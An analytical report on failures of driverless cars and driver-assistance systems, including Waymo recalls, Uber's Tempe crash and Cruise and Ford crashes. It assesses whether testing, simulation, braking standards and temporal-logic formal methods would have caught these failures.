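In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that was being towed backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along a centre turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the next lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collision to a wrong prediction of the pickup's movement. The software had apparently predicted that the pickup would follow behind the tow truck. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt in either collision. Because the cars in a fleet run the same software, one car's error is likely to recur wherever another meets the same scene.

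A Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley drove into a wooden utility pole. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the perception system assigned such poles a low "damage score". Waymo does not define the term, but it presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. The software had therefore detected the pole but misjudged its importance. A backup also failed, because the map lacked the hard road edge it should have shown between the pole and the drivable surface.

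Gates and chains are the most likely examples of objects that a driverless car failed to detect. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software either detected or responded to the barriers, but does not say how many had each cause. A chain across a driveway is thin enough to fall between lidar scan layers at a distance, but nothing in the filing confirms that this happened.

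The flooded-road incident was a clear planning failure. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company began keeping its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May.

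### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. NHPR (2025) quoted a letter in which the school district in Austin, Texas, described one car going by "while the student was still in the road".

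Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why Waymo's cars could move off after yielding to a stopped school bus. Waymo had programmed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, a car waiting behind or beside a stopped school bus could infer that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the road. The car had detected the bus and begun to yield, so the failure was in a wrong inference about the bus and a plan that put clearing the road ahead of waiting.

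Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

The Austin school district had reason to doubt Waymo's software fix. In an email asking Waymo about the fix, NHTSA cited the district's count of 19 illegal school-bus passings (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Five incidents had happened in November, and some of those may have involved cars still waiting for the update. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* mentions another on 1 December. Waymo had updated every car by then, so a delayed update cannot explain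 that incident.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall's software fix for school bus safety violations was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reported Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March, and noted that the total number of incidents is not public.

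Without that total, the word "most" is little help in judging how well the fix worked. The first known incident came only eight weeks before Waymo completed the fix, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year after the fix. Even if the fix had cut the rate of incidents by three quarters, 40 school weeks at the new rate would produce more incidents than eight weeks at the old one. The fix may therefore have removed much of the problem, but it clearly did not remove all of it, unless the later incidents have a separate cause, such as failing to notice the flashing lights. Waymo's lack of citations is also weak evidence, since a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a ticket.

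### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones six times. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures to help its cars deal with closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes under construction.

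Waymo attributed the May events to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Better perception would address a failure to recognise the zone, but it wouldn't help if the software recognised the zone and entered anyway to avoid something else. Waymo amended the filing in July but kept the "and/or".

After the May events, Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it could find and address the causes. The cars evidently returned to California's freeways, because the state barred them in November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state's motor vehicle department said that three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car holding back traffic. Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls.

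One of Waymo's two same-day recalls covers closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries into such lanes and reports that Waymo has no final fix and is keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. The other recall covers intersections where police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes cars that failed to stay stopped for an officer's signals. This seems similar to the school-bus fault, in which a car yielded correctly and then moved too soon, but the similarity doesn't establish a common cause. The Machine Record cites a report that Waymo has already installed an update for this second problem. The same report gives the number of vehicles as 3,871, which is the figure from the June recall and probably a mix-up.

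### How these failures differ from those of driver-assistance cars

The driver-assistance cars mostly recorded the obstacle very late or not at all, whereas the driverless cars usually detected it in good time but misjudged what it would do or how much it mattered. The Uber car in Tempe, which also carried lidar, failed in the same way as the driverless cars, although it had an operator on board.

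Lidar probably explains part of the contrast, but speed must explain some of it. The Cruise car was going less than 20 mph, so even a fairly late detection would have left it room to stop. Most of the fatal driver-assistance crashes happened at around 70 mph. When Waymo's cars moved onto freeways, problems with recognising the scene became more prominent, though the cars were failing to understand signs and cones rather than failing to detect large vehicles in their lane.

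The public record includes minor interpretation errors by driverless cars but few of the minor errors by driver-assistance systems that drivers correct. Waymo recalled its software because one of its cars hit a pole at low speed, but nobody files a report when a driver-assistance system misses a pole and the driver steers around it.

The clearest difference is that most of the driver-assistance cars failed to react to an obstacle, holding their speed or accelerating towards it, while several of the driverless cars failed by carrying out a manoeuvre meant to be safe or considerate. The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while clearing the road after a collision, Waymo's cars passed school buses to avoid obstructing them, and some may have entered construction zones to avoid other hazards. A Level 2 system leaves such decisions to the driver, but a driverless car has to make them itself and can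 make them badly even with an accurate list of the objects around it.

A driverless car also has to deal with what happens after a crash. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating. The driver-assistance systems in the earlier crashes did not need to be able to do that, because a person was responsible for the car before and after the impact.

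The companies also responded differently. Tesla left the choice of road to the driver. Waymo owns its cars and they have no drivers, so it could take them off flood-prone roads the same day and off freeways while it looked for a cause.

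## Would testing have caught these failures?

Waymo learned of its freeway fault from cars already in service. Testing is supposed to find such faults earlier. Developers can accumulate miles on public roads, stage dangerous situations on a closed track, or run the software in simulation and on recorded drives. These methods would have performed very differently here. Accumulating miles would have caught almost none of the failures. Track tests would have exposed most of the driver-assistance failures, though manufacturers or regulators already knew of several of those limits before anyone died. Simulation had the best chance of catching the failures in which a car detected an object and then misjudged it.

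### What 50,000 runs could show

The Uber car was on an 11.2-mile test loop that included downtown Tempe. By the night of the crash, the NTSB reports, Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, which comes to roughly 560,000 miles. Uber's records list no earlier collision in which one of its automated cars hit a pedestrian.

A clean record like this only sets an upper limit on how often the car would hit a pedestrian. If every run carries the same small chance *p* of a collision, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 50,000 clean runs show with 95 percent confidence that the car would hit a pedestrian less than once in about 17,000 runs, or 190,000 miles. Ruling out rarer failures takes more driving. To show with the same confidence that a car kills someone less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet would have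 to drive about 300 million miles without a death.

Even the figure of one in 17,000 is too favorable to the software. Operators were on board to take over, so a run without a collision shows only that the software and the operator together avoided one. The software also changed over those runs. The crash car had version 2018.071.3pl, and if the middle number is a day of the year, that version was six days old at the time of the crash.

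The situation in Tempe was also much rarer than the number of runs suggests. At the NTSB's request, the city counted people for 24 hours in June 2018 along about 500 feet of road around the crash site. It recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 bicyclists, probably more than on a normal day because of a musical event nearby. The count does not show how many crossed the road.

If all 66 pedestrians crossed, each crossing mattered to any car arriving within a 15-second window, and Uber spread its runs evenly over the day, then about 1.1 percent of the 50,000 runs, or some 570, would have encountered someone crossing. If one person a day pushed a bicycle across, the fleet would have encountered that about nine times in all, and less often in the dark. These estimates are rough, but they show how 50,000 runs could include very few encounters like the one that led to this crash, or none.

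Uber's operators said in interviews that they encountered jaywalkers "routinely", according to the factual part of the NTSB's report, although its analysis chapter says "occasionally". Uber therefore knew from its test driving that people crossed away from crosswalks. It also had recordings of some of those crossings, which were more useful as test material than the absence of a crash was as evidence of safety.

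### Staging the danger on a track

Engineers who stage a test do not have to wait for a rare event, but they learn only about the situation they chose. Uber had what it needed to stage a midblock crossing, since it trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, partly to teach them to watch for jaywalkers. The NTSB does not say whether Uber also tested its software with the dummies.

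A simple jaywalking dummy might not have exposed the fault. Uber's software could predict a midblock crossing by a pedestrian it classified consistently, so it could have passed the test if it recognised the dummy easily. A dummy pushing a bicycle would have been a better test. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, staged this after the crash with the same model of Volvo at the same speed. It was testing Volvo's own automatic braking, not Uber's software, but it showed that the scene was easy to build. It is less certain that an engineer would have thought of the bicycle before the crash.

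The Ford crashes are simpler to judge because a stopped car in the lane ahead is one of the oldest scenarios in brake testing. The 2022 Mustang Mach-E did well in tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Euro NCAP, and NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program, which rates new cars for US buyers. The NTSB gives the highest speed at which a car approaches a stopped car in each set of tests. The last column below adds the distance a car needs to stop from that speed if it brakes at 1 g after a 0.2-second delay.

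| Test or crash | Speed (mph) | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS and US program, automatic braking | 25 | 9 m |
| US program, collision warning | 45 | 25 m |
| Euro NCAP | 49.7 | 30 m |
| Philadelphia crash | 72 | 59 m |
| San Antonio crash | 75 | 64 m |

A braking system can easily pass a 25 mph test even if it cannot recognise a stopped car until it is 15 metres away. The Philadelphia Ford first recorded the stopped Elantra at about that distance. Its Euro NCAP results suggest that it could recognise a test target from farther away on a track, but even 30 metres is only half the distance it needed at 72 mph.

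Some tests have since become harder. In April 2025 the IIHS published a protocol that raised its test speed to 43 mph. Euro NCAP's 2024 protocols for cars using adaptive cruise control included cut-outs, in which the car ahead changes lanes and reveals another vehicle, but only at up to 56 mph and with the revealed vehicle moving. Euro NCAP had not run these tests on the Mach-E. A car could therefore do well in all of these tests without being tested against a stopped vehicle at highway speed.

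A 70 mph test could have been proposed without hindsight. The NTSB had already recommended (H-15-4) that NHTSA choose test conditions that reflect real crashes, and NHTSA's research in 2020 showed that tests at higher speeds were feasible. Ford also seems to have known about the weakness, judging by what it told investigators. A test would have measured this limit and given buyers clearer information about it than the owner's manual did. But the test would probably have failed the fourth condition, that somebody act on the result, because Ford was willing to sell the car with the limit.

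### The US standard for automatic braking

In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic braking on new cars and light trucks and sets performance requirements for it. At speeds up to 62 mph, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead of it, even a stationary one. Between 62 and 90.1 mph, its brakes must activate, but the standard does not specify how much they must reduce the impact speed. The requirements also apply at night with low-beam headlights.

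Both Fords were travelling above 62 mph, so only the weaker requirement would have covered them. To illustrate the possible benefit, the NTSB starts with a car at 62 mph, which has to begin braking 146 feet (44.5 metres) from a stationary vehicle to avoid it. It then supposes that a car at 74 mph, or 33.1 metres per second, begins at the same distance. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car covers 6.6 metres at full speed and has 37.9 metres left. At 1 g, the impact speed is

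√(33.1² − 2 × 9.8 × 37.9) ≈ 18.8 metres per second,

or 42 mph. If the braking force instead builds up steadily during the 0.2 seconds, the result is 38 mph. The NTSB's own figure is about 39 mph. It cites a study of US crash data in which the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76 percent at an impact speed of 74 mph and less than 1 percent at 39 mph.

The example shows what good automatic braking could achieve, but the standard doesn't guarantee that performance. A car travelling at 74 mph that began braking only 15 metres from the stopped vehicle would also have activated its brakes, but it would hit the vehicle at about 68 mph. A system good enough to stop from 62 mph would probably detect the vehicle from much farther away. But manufacturers could make the software more cautious about braking at higher speeds to avoid false alarms, as Ford did with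 its cruise control above 65 mph.

Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply, and that date may move. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard and then went to court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since the following month. Before the case began, NHTSA had made only small changes in response to the industry's petitions. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) lists them, including a correction to the test in which a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction.

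On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking mandate by two years, to September 2031. The proposal is still open to public comment, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule, although the title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the delay sound settled. The agency said, without giving figures, that in preliminary tests 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It also asked for data on false alarms and the risks of unexpected braking.

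Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a safety group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Both sides can cite the test results. If current cars can't pass reliably, manufacturers have a case for more time, but a delay would keep cars with this weakness on sale for longer. The results also suggest that the tests work, since they expose the weakness under the combination of speed and darkness present in both Ford crashes.

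The standard would not have helped in several of the Tesla crashes. Harris and colleagues explain that it defines a lead vehicle as one facing the same way as the tested car and ahead of it in the same lane. This definition excludes the trucks that crossed the road at Williston and Delray Beach and the barrier at Mountain View. There is also no comparable federal performance test for automated driving systems, and NHTSA is still planning to ask the public how it should assess them.

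### Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash

Uber later simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of its software. The simulation included the surroundings and the pedestrian's known positions. According to the NTSB, the revised software detected her and labelled her a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It correctly predicted that she would cross into the car's path, began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and avoided the collision.

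The margin was large, since the car needed only about 32 metres to stop from that speed with its revised braking limits. The result is still weak evidence that Uber had fixed the underlying fault. Uber ran the simulation itself, on a single event that its engineers had studied closely while changing the software, so the car would probably have passed even if the fault remained.

The rerun also combined several changes, including the new jaywalking goal and the retained tracking history. The software labelled the pedestrian correctly while she was still far away. If that label then stayed the same, the simulation never tested the retained history, even though the original software had failed because its label kept changing.

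A better test would have included classification errors. With a method called fault injection, engineers can feed the path-prediction software a sequence of wrong labels, such as vehicle, other, vehicle, bicycle, for an object that crosses the road at a steady walking pace, and check whether the software still predicts the crossing. This needs no track or dummy. Uber's old software would very probably have failed this test.

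Uber could have written that test before the crash. Its engineers had built the rule that discarded the history, and no developer can assume that labels will always be right. Writing the test required no foresight about Elaine Herzberg or her bicycle, so it is fairer than a replica of the accident.

### Learning from recorded drives

Replaying ordinary drives might have exposed the same fault. A recording of a jaywalker shows where the person was a few seconds later, so testers can compare that with what the software predicted at the time. Herzberg was walking at about 1.8 metres per second, so a forecast that she would move straight along her lane would have been wrong by 3.6 metres sideways after two seconds, almost the width of the lane. A program could search thousands of recordings for errors of that size without anyone labelling the images by hand.

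Uber had plenty of such material because its cameras recorded continuously. Staff regularly reviewed parts of the video while developing the system, and operators tagged moments when they had taken control in a potentially hazardous situation. The NTSB does not report how many of those tags involved pedestrians or whether the software also kept changing its labels for other jaywalkers. If the software usually recognised people without bicycles immediately, the search might have found little. Replay therefore had a reasonable chance of catching the Tempe fault, though a lower one than fault injection.

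Replay becomes less reliable once the new software acts differently from the old, because the recording contains only what the sensors measured from the car's actual position. If the new software braked two seconds earlier, the car would be somewhere else, and other people might react differently. Engineers then have to simulate both the sensor data and the traffic. Simulated data can be much cleaner than real data. When Volvo simulated how its own braking system would have handled the Tempe crash, for example, it assumed ideal sensors. Such a simulation can test the response to a correct list of objects, but not whether the perception system would have produced one. The NTSB does not say how Uber produced the sensor data for its rerun, and the claim that the software would have labelled Herzberg correctly depends heavily on how that was done.

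### Choosing the scenarios

A simulator can run any number of situations, but engineers have to choose which ones. In scenario-based testing, they start with a general description, such as a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. They then set a range for each thing that can vary, including the car's speed, the pedestrian's pace, the lighting and any parked cars that block the view. Six variables with ten values each give a million combinations, so engineers test a sample or use software to search for the combinations that bring the car closest to a collision.

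*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested whether failures found in simulation also happen on a real road surface. The researchers used software to generate pedestrian crossings in a simulator, then staged a selection of them on a track with a real automated car. More than half of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and nearly all the safe ones remained safe. These results are encouraging for a small early experiment, and they suggest using simulation to find likely failures and track tests to confirm them. They do not show that the search covered everything that can happen on a street.

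The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken, because the system was not good enough for the situation or its designers had specified the wrong behaviour. The Tempe crash fits this description, since the car reported no sensor or system failure. So does the Cruise crash in San Francisco, where Exponent found no faulty component that could have contributed.

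ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are safe or unsafe and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to find an unsafe scenario before they can fix or avoid it. Driving on public roads helps them do this because traffic produces combinations of conditions that nobody would have thought to list. Engineers can then vary and repeat each scenario a fleet finds, but they can't prove that no unknown unsafe scenarios remain.

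Uber knew each part of the dangerous scenario in Tempe. It knew that people jaywalked and that labels could be wrong, and it had itself decided that a new label would erase an object's history. But it apparently had not considered the three together. A developer can look for such combinations at a desk, by asking what would happen under each design rule if its inputs were wrong.

### Testing every new release

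Software updates introduced some of the faults. Regression testing means rerunning existing tests after every change to the software to check that it still does what it did before. Simulation suits this well because it can repeat thousands of scenarios overnight.

The Cruise car that hit an articulated bus in March 2023 had a fault that Cruise traced to a software release ten weeks earlier. Articulated buses were common in San Francisco, and it is not unusual for one to slow down after leaving its stop. A simulation in which the rear section hides the front one would very likely have exposed the fault, provided it also modelled what the sensors could no longer see. Cruise had corrected software in its cars two days after the crash, which suggests the fault was easy to reproduce once engineers had the scenario.

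Waymo's school-bus fault also followed an update, and traffic law already specified the required behaviour. A test would only need to place the car behind a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and check that it stays there, even during a long wait. The cars often yielded first and moved off later, so a test that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a success.

Fixes need testing too, because a change that makes a car brake more readily may also make it brake unnecessarily. Uber tested shorter versions of its one-second hold on emergency braking before removing the hold entirely. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The crash had happened on a road where the car drove at 45 mph, so Uber would have had to repeat the check at that speed before relying on the result for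 such a road.

The test collection should also include scenarios based on past collisions. Waymo's cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers 16 times over two years before the company recalled the software. The collisions may have had different causes, but after the first few, a simulated driveway with a chain across it was an easy test to think of.

### Which tests needed hindsight?

In the table, the evidence that someone could have written a test before a crash is something that already existed, such as a training course, a research project, a traffic law or an earlier recommendation. This evidence is more reliable than the details investigators publish afterwards, which make nearly any crash look testable. "Caught" means that the test would have met all four conditions, including that somebody would have acted on the result.

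| Crash or fault | Test most likely to expose it | Could it have been written beforehand? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Crossing object with changing labels, in simulation | Yes; Uber knew about jaywalkers and its own history rule | Probably caught |
| Williston, 2016, and Delray Beach, 2019 | Vehicle crossing the car's path, on a track | Yes; NHTSA's research had already used such tests | Exposed, but not caught |
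| Culver City, 2018 | Cut-out revealing a stopped vehicle at about 30 mph | Yes; an ordinary event in slow traffic | Probably exposed; action uncertain |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Lane that splits before a barrier, on a track | Yes, for the split; the damaged barrier needed hindsight | Probably exposed; action uncertain |
| San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024 | Stopped car at 70 mph in the dark | Yes; the NTSB had asked for realistic test conditions | Exposed, but not caught |
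| San Francisco, 2023: first contact | Pedestrian thrown into the lane by another car | Mostly hindsight | Probably not caught |
| San Francisco, 2023: pull-over | Contact with a person at different points on the bumper | Yes; the car's response depended on the side of impact | Probably caught |
| Cruise and the articulated bus, 2023 | Slowing bus with its front section hidden | Yes; a common vehicle on the car's roads | Probably caught |
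| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Long wait behind a stopped school bus, after each release | Yes; the law set the required behaviour | Probably caught |
| Waymo and the towed pickup, 2023 | Vehicle towed backwards and at an angle | Towing, yes; this angle, doubtful | Uncertain |

For the Tesla and Ford crashes, the missing step was usually a decision to act on a known limitation rather than another test. NHTSA's research had already exposed the problem with crossing vehicles, and the industry left them out of the specification. Repeating the test before the Delray Beach crash would have given Tesla little new information, but it might have changed the outcome if a failure had obliged the company to restrict Autopilot to roads without cross traffic.

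Few engineers would have scripted a test for the first part of the San Francisco crash, in which a pedestrian landed in front of the car after another driver hit her. Koopman reports that Cruise staff considered the demand for such a test absurd, which suggests that they hadn't written one. A more general test, in which two road users next to the car are about to collide, was easier to think of. It would have shown that the software checked only for conflicts with the car's path. But the engineers would still have had to decide that the car should slow down for someone else's collision, and that requirement was less obvious before the crash.

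The pull-over did not depend on such an unlikely chain of events. A natural test of Cruise's rule for choosing between an emergency stop and a pull-over would simulate contact with a person at points all along the front bumper and check whether the software identifies the correct side each time. To reproduce this failure, the simulation would have needed a realistic model of what lidar detects at very short range, where the real car could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg. With perfect simulated sensors, the software would have located her correctly and passed the test.

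## Would formal methods have caught them?

Testing for the Tempe fault covers only some sequences of wrong labels, while a proof can cover all of them. But a proof needs an exact statement of what the software must do, and engineers can write one for only some parts of a perception system. They can specify how the software should store an object's past positions, but not which patterns of pixels are a truck. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that specifying this is impossible even for handwritten digits, let alone for objects on a city street.

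Engineers therefore use formal methods around perception in four ways:

- They verify the ordinary software around the neural network, such as the code that tracks objects or selects a manoeuvre.
- They check the network's output against rules about how objects behave over time, for example that a car cannot vanish in the middle of a road.
- They prove that a driving rule prevents collisions, provided that the car's perception is correct.
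- They certify the network itself, usually by proving that a small change to an image cannot change its label.

Verifying the ordinary software would probably have caught the Tempe fault and some of the faults in driverless taxis. None of the four methods would reliably have caught the driver-assistance crashes, in which the obstacle was missing from the object list or appeared on it too late.

### A rule for Tempe

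Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's tracking history whenever it changed her label. A rule against this is easy to put into words: if an object in the current scan is the same physical object as one in the previous scan, and its label has changed, the software must still hold the positions it had stored. In temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic, the rule is

□ ∀*p*, *o*: ( same(*p*, *o*) ∧ label(*p*) ≠ label(*o*) ) → hist(*p*) ⊆ hist(*o*)

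Here *p* is any object in the previous scan, *o* is any object in the current one, and hist is the set of stored positions. The symbol □ means "at every scan", ∀ means "for all", ∧ means "and", → means "implies", and ⊆ means the second set contains everything in the first. A practical version would let the software delete positions more than a few seconds old.

The table applies the rule to the NTSB's timeline.

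| Seconds before impact | Label | Earlier positions kept? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None exist yet | Does not apply |
| 5.2 | Vehicle to other | No | Violated |
| 4.2 | Other to vehicle | No | Violated |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, unchanged | Yes, since 4.2 | Does not apply |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several changes between vehicle and other | No, at each change | Violated each time |
| 2.6 | To bicycle | No | Violated |
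| 2.5 | Bicycle, unchanged | Yes, since 2.6 | Does not apply |
| 1.5 | Bicycle to other | No | Violated |
| 1.2 | Other to bicycle | No | Violated |

The violation at 5.2 seconds is the least certain, because the label's source changed from radar to lidar at that moment and the software may never have linked the two detections. The later violations all involve lidar alone. At 4.2 seconds the Volvo was about 80 metres away, almost twice the 42 metres it needed to stop within Uber's braking limits, so an alarm on the road would have come early enough.

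It is less clear what the car should have done in response to the alarm. If labels often change in ordinary traffic, a car that slows at every change will often brake needlessly. It makes more sense to apply the rule to the design, before the car drives.

### Checking the design without a picture

To check the tracker formally, an engineer describes it as a small machine that stores an object's current label and past positions. The engineer treats the neural network as an unknown that may produce any label at any scan. A model checker, a program that explores every state the machine can reach, then searches for a violation. In Uber's design, it would find one after two scans, when the label changes from "vehicle" to "other" and the tracker discards the object's past positions.

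This search needs no sensor data, and it would expose the fault no matter how accurate the network was, because a single change of label is enough to trigger it. The fault injection test described earlier would probably find the fault too, but it would check only the label sequences that the testers tried.

A design check works here because people wrote the faulty rule and others can read it. The NTSB states that the system's design "excluded tracking history for nonpersisting objects", meaning objects whose label had changed. The code did what Uber designed it to do, so a proof that the code matched the design would have succeeded. To catch the fault, an engineer needed a requirement that was not part of the design, such as that the system must never discard a sound measurement because a label is doubtful. Someone could reasonably have written this requirement before the crash, because no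 developer can assume that labels will always be right.

The same kind of check would have given reason to question Uber's one-second hold on braking. For a stationary obstacle that the car could not steer around, the hold began only when the car could no longer stop in time, so the software could reach its next instruction, to brake hard to prevent a crash, only if its first estimate was wrong. Formal tools are good at finding instructions that a program can never reach.

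### When are two detections the same object?

The hard part of the Tempe rule is defining "same". If a monitor identifies objects by the tracker's identification numbers, and the tracker issues a new number whenever an object's label changes, the monitor will treat the relabeled object as a new one. The software will then pass even though it lost the object's history.

Arizona State University's *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, a patent on temporal-logic checks, calls it "a necessary assumption" that the perception algorithm can match objects across frames, so the checks depend on part of the system they evaluate.

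Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues offer a partial workaround in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022). If the numbers are unreliable, their rules can instead match objects whose outlines overlap from one frame to the next. But the published version also requires the two objects to have the same label, so it would skip the cases that mattered in Tempe, where the label changed between frames.

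Matching by position without the label condition would probably have worked for Herzberg. At her walking pace, she moved only about 18 centimetres in a tenth of a second, and nobody else is known to have been close to her on the road. In a crowd, the same method could give one person the history of someone walking past them.

A worked example from Hekmatnejad and colleagues shows how easily one object ID can refer to two different objects. In the first frame of a street scene, object 3 is a pedestrian near the middle of the image. In the next frame, 0.04 seconds later, object 3 is a different pedestrian about 350 pixels to the right. A rule that used the ID to compare "the same object" across those frames would compare two different people.

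This problem arises when engineers run the rule on real data, but not when they check the design, because there they can stipulate that the model contains one object.

### What logic checks have found in real data

*Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles Using Quality Temporal Logic* (Dokhanchi, Amor and colleagues, 2018) introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic, a language for such rules. Older temporal logics handle a fixed set of signals, such as speed and distance, but a perception system produces a list of objects whose length changes. Rules in the new language can refer to every object in a frame, along with its label and the network's confidence in it. They can also store the time of one frame and compare objects in that frame with objects in later ones.

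An example comes from Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, a summary of the research programme. If the detector labels an object a cyclist with a confidence above 0.7, it should still label that object a cyclist in the next five frames, with a confidence above 0.6:

□( *x*. ∀*id*@*x*, ( C(*x*, *id*) = Cyclist ∧ P(*x*, *id*) > 0.7 ) → □( *y*. ( *x* ≤ *y* ∧ *y* ≤ *x* + 5 ) → ( C(*y*, *id*) = Cyclist ∧ P(*y*, *id*) > 0.6 ) ) )

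C is the label, P is the confidence, and *x* and *y* are frame numbers. The researchers checked the rule against the output of SqueezeDet, a neural network, on KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives. The output violated the rule because the network detected no cyclist in frames 84 and 85. The check did not require hand-labeled images.

They then relaxed the rule to accept a pedestrian within 40 pixels of where the cyclist had been, and the same recording passed. The relaxed rule is sensible if the rest of the software treats the two labels alike. In Uber's design, changing the label from cyclist to pedestrian would have erased the object's history, so a rule about labels has to take account of what the car does with them.

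A 2019 account from USC Viterbi, some of the researchers' engineering school, describes a follow-up with SqueezeDet and another network, YOLO. The networks most often missed or mislabelled objects, but they also commonly detected objects that were not there. In one mislabelling, a network called a cyclist a pedestrian because the bicycle's tyre, seen from behind, looked like a thin vertical line. The account also states that the software in Tempe had classified the pedestrian as a "false positive". This does not fit the NTSB's timeline, in which the software gave her a label and a predicted path almost throughout.

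Hekmatnejad and colleagues extended the language with geometry to create Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, whose rules can also cover overlap, distance and hidden objects. Citing the Tempe crash, they propose that a detector should give each new object a label within one second and then never change it. In six consecutive KITTI frames, SqueezeDet broke this rule by relabelling a cyclist as a pedestrian, so a person with a bicycle was evidently a hard case for more than one system. The paper's data show that SqueezeDet reported both a cyclist and a pedestrian in nearly the same place in three of the six frames.

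This label rule gives weaker protection than the history rule, because Uber's software would have satisfied it by steadily classifying Herzberg as a vehicle. The label rule is also much harder to prove, since it depends on what the network recognises, whereas the history rule depends only on how the software stores its measurements.

The same researchers also checked KITTI's human-made labels. Under one of their rules, an object far from the edge of the image can disappear only if something hides it. They used this rule to find inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of the 21 recordings. Developers train networks on labels like these and score them against the same labels, so errors can enter both the system and its test unnoticed.

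Checks can also run during a drive. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues built a tool for this, described in *PerceMon* (2021). One of their rules requires that any object detected with high confidence away from the edges of the image was also detected in the previous frame. Each check took about 7 microseconds with two objects in view and roughly 0.6 milliseconds with ten. That is still fast enough for driving, but the time rises steeply with the number of objects. They tested the tool in simulated scenes that included a cyclist crossing a dark road, and reported how fast it ran but not how many failures it found.

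In *Safety Monitoring for Pedestrian Detection in Adverse Conditions* (2023), Mallick, Ghosal and colleagues tested networks on real dash-cam videos of pedestrians crossing in front of a car. Their lenient rule required that once a network had detected a person with a confidence of at least 0.3, the confidence stay above 0.25 for the next four frames. Standard YOLO failed in all four foggy clips and in two of six night clips. In each failure, the score implies that it lost the pedestrian completely. A version that first adjusts the image for fog and darkness passed in all ten. Ten clips are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that the method can compare two networks without a set of correct answers.

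All these rules need a detection to start from, so a network that never detects the pedestrian passes Mallick's rule. There is no record of the Williston car identifying the truck, so a consistency rule would have had nothing to compare.

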